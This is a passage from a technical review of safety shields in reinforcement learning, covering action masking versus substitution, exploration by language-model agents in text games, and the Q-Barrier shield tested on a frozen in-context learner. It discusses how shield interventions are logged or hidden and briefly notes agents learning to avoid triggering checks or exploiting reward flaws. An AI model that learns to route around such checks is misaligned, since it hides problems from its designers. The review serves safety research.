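| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| PPO, numerical actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |

The masking column has no percentages because a mask does not override proposals. For masks, the researchers instead reported a figure based on the size of the allowed set.

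With numerical actions, masking gave the best reward with TD3 and the worst with PPO, so the learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the type of shield. The PPO results also varied widely between runs. With discrete actions, the unshielded agent did best and broke no safety rules once trained, so the shields only reduced performance at that stage. In the simpler pendulum task, most trained agents rarely triggered the shield, and the methods performed about equally well.

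Penalizing interventions could help a lot. For discrete PPO with the safe controller as fallback, the penalty lowered the share of overridden steps from 41% to 1% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that telling an agent about its mask might have a similar benefit, but leave this for future work.

### How language models explore

Language models often explore poorly even without a shield. Researchers commonly measure this with *suffix failures*, runs where the learner never picks the best arm again after a certain round. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses this measure because long runs are expensive and 20 trials are too few to estimate average reward well. A learner with many early suffix failures is unlikely to find the best arm even with more time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more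 random, strongly affected how well the paper's agent explored.

In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on bandits had lower regret over 300 rounds than before training, but they abandoned the best arm for good more often. They settled on one arm sooner, which works in most runs but fails badly in the rest. For such a learner, overrides probably do the most harm in the first few rounds, because they replace evidence about usable arms just before the learner settles on one.

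Language models can also waste proposals on invalid actions. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that a language model has to write its choice, whereas a classical algorithm such as UCB selects an arm directly. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of game-playing agents, tracks the share of proposed actions that fail. It separates answers with no executable call from calls for actions that aren't allowed, such as pressing a forbidden key. A list of allowed actions mainly helps with the second kind of failure.

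The wording of a list of allowed actions may also affect exploration. According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a model's associations with the options bias its exploration. This is a reason to be cautious with prompts that describe the allowed actions as promising, as the verbalized action masking prompt did.

### Text games with and without a list of commands

In a text game, the player can type anything, but the game accepts few commands at any moment. *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) describes the admissible share as tiny. The game rejects commands that are impossible or unclear, whereas a shield refuses dangerous ones, but both kinds of refusal slow exploration about equally.

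*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on 122 such games without giving them a command list. The prompt asked for a short phrase and suggested typing "help" when stuck. Weaker models often could not work out which phrases a game would accept or why a command had failed, so they made no progress. The best agents, which used models from early 2025, scored at most 13.4 out of 100 on games written for human players. The length of these games also lowered scores, so a command list alone would not have solved the problem.

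ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, returns informative error messages, while ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, returns "Nothing happens" after every failed command. ALFWorld tasks take about 6 commands on average, against 42 in ScienceWorld, yet the best model without extended reasoning scored 75 in ALFWorld and 82 in ScienceWorld. This is only weak evidence that explaining a rejection makes exploration more efficient, because ALFWorld also gives no credit for partial success, and the best score among reasoning models was slightly higher in ALFWorld than in ScienceWorld.

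In an example from *RewardFlow* (2026), an agent standing at a cabinet types "go to cabinet 1" again and gets a bare refusal, "Nothing happens". This uses up a step, and because the refusal replaces a description of the scene, the new entry in the history does not show where the agent is. *RewardFlow* leaves such replies out when it estimates which actions led to progress. Deleting them from a frozen agent's history would save space but also remove the evidence that the command fails.

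ALFWorld can also supply a list of the admissible commands at each step. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) runs the game with and without this list. Without it, the prompt contains 11 command templates, such as "open (receptacle)", and the agent has to work out which objects fit and whether the action is currently possible. The list removes the need to work this out, but it does not show which cabinet holds the apple.

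Finding the right place can matter more than avoiding invalid commands. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a new ALFWorld agent with one trained by an existing method, GiGPO. The new agent succeeded in 95.3% of tasks, against 89.1% for the GiGPO agent, and revisited places less often (18.9% against 31.5%). Its commands were no more likely to be admissible overall, but its next command after an invalid one was more often admissible.

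Blocking an unproductive action can help an agent explore, especially early in a run. In *ProAS* (2026), researchers took a failed 50-step run in ALFWorld, blocked one unproductive action, and let the agent continue from that point 50 times. When they blocked the action at step 3, 24% of the continuations recovered. The share fell to 16% at step 28, 10% at step 40 and zero at step 47. The later attempts also had fewer steps left, so the decline does not measure the effect of the block alone.

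### When the rule is too strict

Regret may not include the reward lost when a rule forbids too much. In a sleeping bandit, regret compares the learner only with the best available arm. Suppose arm A is harmless and gives a reward of 0.9 per round, but a faulty rule masks it, and the best remaining arm, B, gives 0.6. A learner that always plays B has no regret, but over 500 rounds it collects 150 less reward than it could have without the rule.

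Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious shield may leave an agent only trivial options, such as standing at the side of the road forever. With a mask, this problem may not be visible in the record of executed actions. If the map of SafeDarkRoom wrongly marks a free cell as an obstacle, the agent never enters that cell, and its history looks like that of an agent with a correct map.

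A substituting shield can log rejected proposals for its designers, even if it keeps them out of the agent's input. If the agent visits a neighbouring cell 50 times and proposes the blocked move on 30% of those visits, the log will contain about 15 rejections of the same harmless move, which gives the designers a reason to check the map.

A mask on the network's outputs can provide similar information if the system stores the probabilities from before masking. In the same example, it would record that the mask removed an average probability of 0.3. This information is harder to get when the agent reads a list of allowed actions, because the list has already influenced its choice. For example, a language model that follows a list of allowed tools may never mention that it needed one that wasn't on the list.

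A log of rejected proposals shows which actions the agent tried to take, but not whether they would have been safe. An action can appear often because it is useful, because it exploits a flaw in the reward, or because the agent cannot detect the danger, so someone still has to test it. The log also becomes less informative as the agent adapts. A penalty that cuts overrides from 41% of steps to 1% reduces wasted proposals, but it also removes most of the evidence that a rule is too strict. Designers who want to find such errors should therefore look at the earliest rejections, before the agent has learned to avoid proposing forbidden actions.

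## Measurements on a frozen in-context learner under a shield

Most experiments on shields use agents that update their weights. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* instead measures a shield's effect on a frozen learner, SCARED, which also works without a shield and so can be run alone for comparison. The shield, called the Q-Barrier, estimates the danger of each action from the same history that the agent reads, without a map of the obstacles.

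### SCARED without a shield

To train an agent to keep to a budget, researchers usually subtract a penalty from its return, scaled by a multiplier λ. Moeini and colleagues found that a separate multiplier for each episode made training unstable, because the multipliers for later episodes were updated less often. They used one multiplier for all episodes and maximised

E[G(1) + … + G(K)] − λ · Σ max(0, E[C(k)] − δ), summed over the episodes k

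Suppose the budget δ is 5 and two episodes cost 8 and 2. The penalty is 3λ, because the first episode is 3 over budget. Lowering the second cost from 2 to 1 would not reduce the penalty, so the agent is not trained to be more cautious in an episode already within budget. After each update, λ rises if any episode is over budget and falls if every episode is under it.

Moeini and colleagues proved that the policies where this procedure can settle are exactly the best policies within the budget, if the constrained problem meets some standard conditions. They did not prove that training reaches such a policy. The proof also does not guarantee that a finite network will stay within its budget in rooms unlike those it was trained on.

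They therefore tested SCARED in five environments: SafeDarkRoom, two in which a simulated robot (Point or Car) had to find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles, and two in which a walking robot (HalfCheetah or Ant) had a target speed that varied between tasks. In all five, return rose and cost fell as the history grew. A larger budget led to a higher return, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget.

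A version of algorithm distillation trained on the logs of a safe learning algorithm did worse than SCARED, although it had about 25 million weights and SCARED had 6 million. It learned more slowly in SafeDarkRoom and failed to reduce cost for Point and Car. Two methods that updated their weights during the test did not learn to behave safely either, which suggests that the record of earlier episodes was important to SCARED's success.

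### From a predicted cost to a mask

SCARED can still choose an action that is likely to cost more than the budget has left. The Q-Barrier checks for this at every step:

1. A network encodes the history and the current state as a vector.
2. For each candidate action, four critics estimate the total cost from now until the end of the episode. The shield uses the highest estimate.
3. The shield subtracts this estimate from the remaining budget. The result is the action's *margin*.
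4. The soft version of the shield makes actions with a negative margin less probable, and the hard version removes them.
5. The system draws an action from the new probabilities and executes it.

The soft version multiplies an action's probability by e^(−x), where x is the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, or 0 if it fits. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take the earlier example of three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose their predicted costs are 5, 1.5 and 1:

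| Remaining budget | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.57, 0.38) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| 0.5 | (0.02, 0.47, 0.51) | (0, 0, 1) |

With a budget of 2, the hard version is an ordinary mask on the network's outputs. When the budget is 0.5, no action fits within it, so the hard version executes the one with the lowest predicted cost, as a substituting shield might. The soft version always has actions to choose from. When none fits, the remaining budget scales all the weights equally and cancels out, so the shield favours actions with lower predicted cost.

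The implementation applies this formula to rescaled costs. It also loosens the test by multiplying the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, so an action can pass even if its predicted cost is somewhat over budget.

Without a map, the shield cannot reliably prevent the first collision, because nothing in the agent's history shows the obstacle at (6, 5) when the agent first reaches (5, 5). Both the agent and the shield can then learn from that collision.

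The shield's choices also add no information about the room beyond what is in the history. If the budget is treated as known, they therefore satisfy Lee and colleagues' assumption that recorded actions depend only on the state and earlier data. In this case, a history of executed actions does not mislead an ideal learner, even if nothing marks the shield's influence.

### Eight proposals when actions are numbers

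The robots' actions are continuous, so the shield cannot score them all and instead scores eight proposals drawn from SCARED's policy. The soft version favours proposals that fit the budget. The hard version picks at random among those that fit. If none fits, it executes the one that exceeds the budget least.

Let α be the probability that a single proposal fits. If at least one of the eight fits, the hard version's choice has the same distribution as under a mask, for the same reason that resampling does. The executed policy is therefore

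[1 − (1 − α)⁸] · masked policy + (1 − α)⁸ · cheapest of eight

The shield falls back to the cheapest action in only 0.4% of steps if half of the policy's proposals fit the remaining budget, but in 85% of steps if 2% fit. The same algorithm can therefore behave almost entirely like a mask or mostly like a substituting shield, depending on the policy and the budget left.

### Results against SCARED

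The researchers tested both agents on 100 new tasks per environment, with budgets of 1 to 15 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 to 50 for Point and Car, and 0 to 5 for the walking robots. They used the soft version for the main results. These are the averages per episode in three of the environments:

| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
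| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.36 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.75 | 154.26 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

SafeDarkRoom and Ant improved on both measures. HalfCheetah became much safer but lost 39% of its return.

For Point and Car, the shielded agent earned more reward in the early episodes but also had higher costs. Its cost first fell below SCARED's in the third episode for Point and in the second for Car. Over the remaining episodes, its cost averaged 2.99 to SCARED's 4.0 for Point, and 2.37 to 2.95 for Car. In a separate comparison across budgets, which averaged cost over the whole run, the reductions were only 2.1% for Point and 1.0% for Car. The higher costs at the start may have offset most of the later reductions.

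Whether this counts as safe depends on how the limit is defined. Moeini and colleagues set a limit for every episode, while the Q-Barrier paper limits only the average over all episodes, so later episodes below the limit can offset early ones above it. By this looser standard, the shielded agent met most of the budgets tested and exceeded only those close to zero.

The shield's advantage in SafeDarkRoom was largest when the budget was tight. With a budget near 1, the shielded agent reached the goal in more than 40 of 50 episodes, while SCARED reached it in fewer than 10 because it had become too cautious to explore. Using a shield during training can make an agent less cautious. If the shield keeps costs down, the penalty multiplier tends to rise less, and the policy does not have to learn as much caution. The paper does not test this explanation.

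### How much of the gain comes from the shield

The shielded agent differs from SCARED in more than the check at run time. Its network also learned to predict the next encoded state, the reward and the cost, which shaped the encoding that the critics use. In SafeDarkRoom, its policy had also trained under the shield. The researchers tested some of these parts separately there:

| Version | Return | Cost |
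|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| Prediction training, no shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Shield, no prediction training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
| Both, one critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Both, two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| Both, four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Prediction training alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain in return, but it raised the cost. Adding the shield then cut the cost by more than half. Without prediction training, the shielded agent had a slightly higher cost than SCARED, so a shield with poorly informed critics offered little protection. Return rose steadily with the number of critics, though the cost was higher with two critics than with one.

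Another test compared the Q-Barrier with a rule that penalises predicted cost regardless of the remaining budget. At the standard strength, the Q-Barrier had a higher return (0.769 against 0.633) and a slightly lower cost (1.750 against 1.833). At double the strength, both rules had a return of about 0.59, but the Q-Barrier had a lower cost (1.49 against 1.63). An agent with unused budget benefits from being allowed to spend it. Neither rule was better on both measures at every strength.

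In the same test, weakening the Q-Barrier's penalty tenfold at run time, without retraining, raised the return only from 0.769 to 0.780 and the cost only from 1.750 to 1.816. Either the shield rarely had to change a choice, or a tenth of the penalty was enough. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the cost to 0.948, but the return fell to 0.218. Both agents in this test lacked the prediction training, so these results may not apply to the full system.

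### Soft and hard versions, and the number of candidates

Removing actions that failed the test (the hard version) instead of making them less probable (the soft version) made little difference in most environments. This is plausible because the soft version already avoided nearly all of these actions. They made up 1.6% of its executed actions in SafeDarkRoom, 1.3% for Point, 2.0% for Car and 4.5% for Ant. In SafeDarkRoom, the hard version had slightly lower cost and return.

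For HalfCheetah, the figure was 25.8%, and the hard version increased both return and cost. The effect of the number of proposals helps to explain why. Among steps with some budget left, a single proposal passed the test in 78.5%, and at least one of 16 proposals passed in only 79.5%. If each proposal had the same independent chance of passing, all 16 would practically never fail together. The failures were concentrated in particular situations, about a fifth of the total, where the critics rejected almost everything the policy proposed, so drawing more proposals from the same policy does not help there.

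Return and cost barely changed for Point and Car when the number of candidates was 4, 8, 16 or 32. With the hard version, more candidates raised both return and cost for the walking robots. The higher cost is surprising, since the lowest cost among 32 candidates should be no higher than the lowest among 4. One possible reason is that picking the lowest of many estimates favours actions whose cost the critics underestimate.

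### Why the critics may overestimate cost

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that under a shield the critic should learn from the executed action, not only the proposed one. The Q-Barrier's critics do this for the present step, but to estimate later cost, their training draws the next action from the policy without the shield. The estimates are therefore too high if the shield would prevent some of that cost, and taking the highest of four estimates raises them further.

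Drawing the next action this way corresponds to what Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, which ignores later interventions, so the policy has little reason to steer around the shield. The match is not exact, because in SafeDarkRoom the policy also imitated some actions that the shield had influenced.

The paper links the excessive caution in HalfCheetah to errors in predicting the next encoded state, which were about five times as large as in any other environment. The link can only be indirect, because the shield does not use these predictions at run time. The prediction errors also shifted the cost estimates less in HalfCheetah (0.04) than in SafeDarkRoom (0.36), although the cost units differ between environments. The poor predictions may mean that the encoding leaves out information the critics need.

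### What the proof guarantees

The paper proves a bound on how much of the margin remains after one step:

next margin ≥ present margin − B − L · ε

The present margin is for the action taken, and the next margin is for the lowest-cost candidate in the following state. B is the amount by which the critics' estimate for the action falls short of the cost of this step plus their estimate for the remaining steps. The other term allows for errors in predicting the next encoded state. The proof assumes that these errors never exceed ε and that the cost estimates change by at most L per unit of change in the encoded state.

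Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the action has a predicted cost of 3, so its margin is 2. If B is 0.5 and L · ε is 0.2, the next margin is at least 1.3. This means at least one candidate in the next state will have a predicted cost at least 1.3 below the remaining budget.

The bound does not ensure that the agent picks that candidate. It also relies on the critics' estimates and does not cover actions that pass only because the implementation loosened the test. A second bound, for a whole episode, adds up the errors from every step and the amount by which each chosen action's predicted cost exceeds the lowest among the candidates. If these total 0.1 per step, the agent could exceed its cost budget by 3 in a 30-step episode.

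Measurements on the trained critics show how loose the guarantee is in practice. B was zero, as it should be, on about 90% of steps for Point, Car and Ant, but only 72% for SafeDarkRoom and 71% for HalfCheetah. SafeDarkRoom had some of the best results and HalfCheetah had the most mixed, so the tightness of the bound is a poor predictor of how well the shield works.

### Longer runs

The frozen networks had a more serious weakness when they ran for longer than in training. Point and Car had trained on histories of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. The researchers let them continue for 100 episodes, always showing them only the latest 1,500 steps:

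| Robot | Episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 |
| Point | 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 |
| Car | 20 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
| Car | 50 | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| Car | 100 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

Car almost stopped reaching its goal, and Point's cost rose more than sixfold while the shield was still running. Limiting the input to a familiar length did not prevent this.

Training on shorter histories caused a similar decline in SafeDarkRoom. A network trained on 300 steps was ahead of one trained on 1,500 steps after 10 episodes, but by episode 50 its cost was 4.66, compared with 0.62 for the other network.

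A shield that relies on the agent's history can fail at the same time as the agent. The policy and the critics share an encoder, so a history unlike those in training can distort both the policy's choice of action and the critics' evaluation of it. A shield with its own map of the obstacles would not have this weakness, but someone would have to supply the map.

### What the experiments hold constant

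The Q-Barrier paper's notation implies that the history contains only executed actions at test time, as in training. The paper describes no input that marks the shield's influence. In SafeDarkRoom, the system draws an action only once, from the adjusted probabilities, so it has no rejected proposal to record. For the robots, the history omits the seven proposals that the shield did not select.

The history therefore does not record the shield's interventions in any environment, so the experiments do not test whether disclosing them would help. The experiments also do not compare masking with substitution under the same rule. The grid agent always chooses from adjusted probabilities, and the robots always have their proposals filtered, so any difference between masking and substitution could come from the environment. SafeDarkRoom could support both comparisons with small changes. The shield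 could execute "stay" whenever the agent drew a forbidden move, and the history could mark each replacement, provided that the network had learned to interpret such marks during pretraining.
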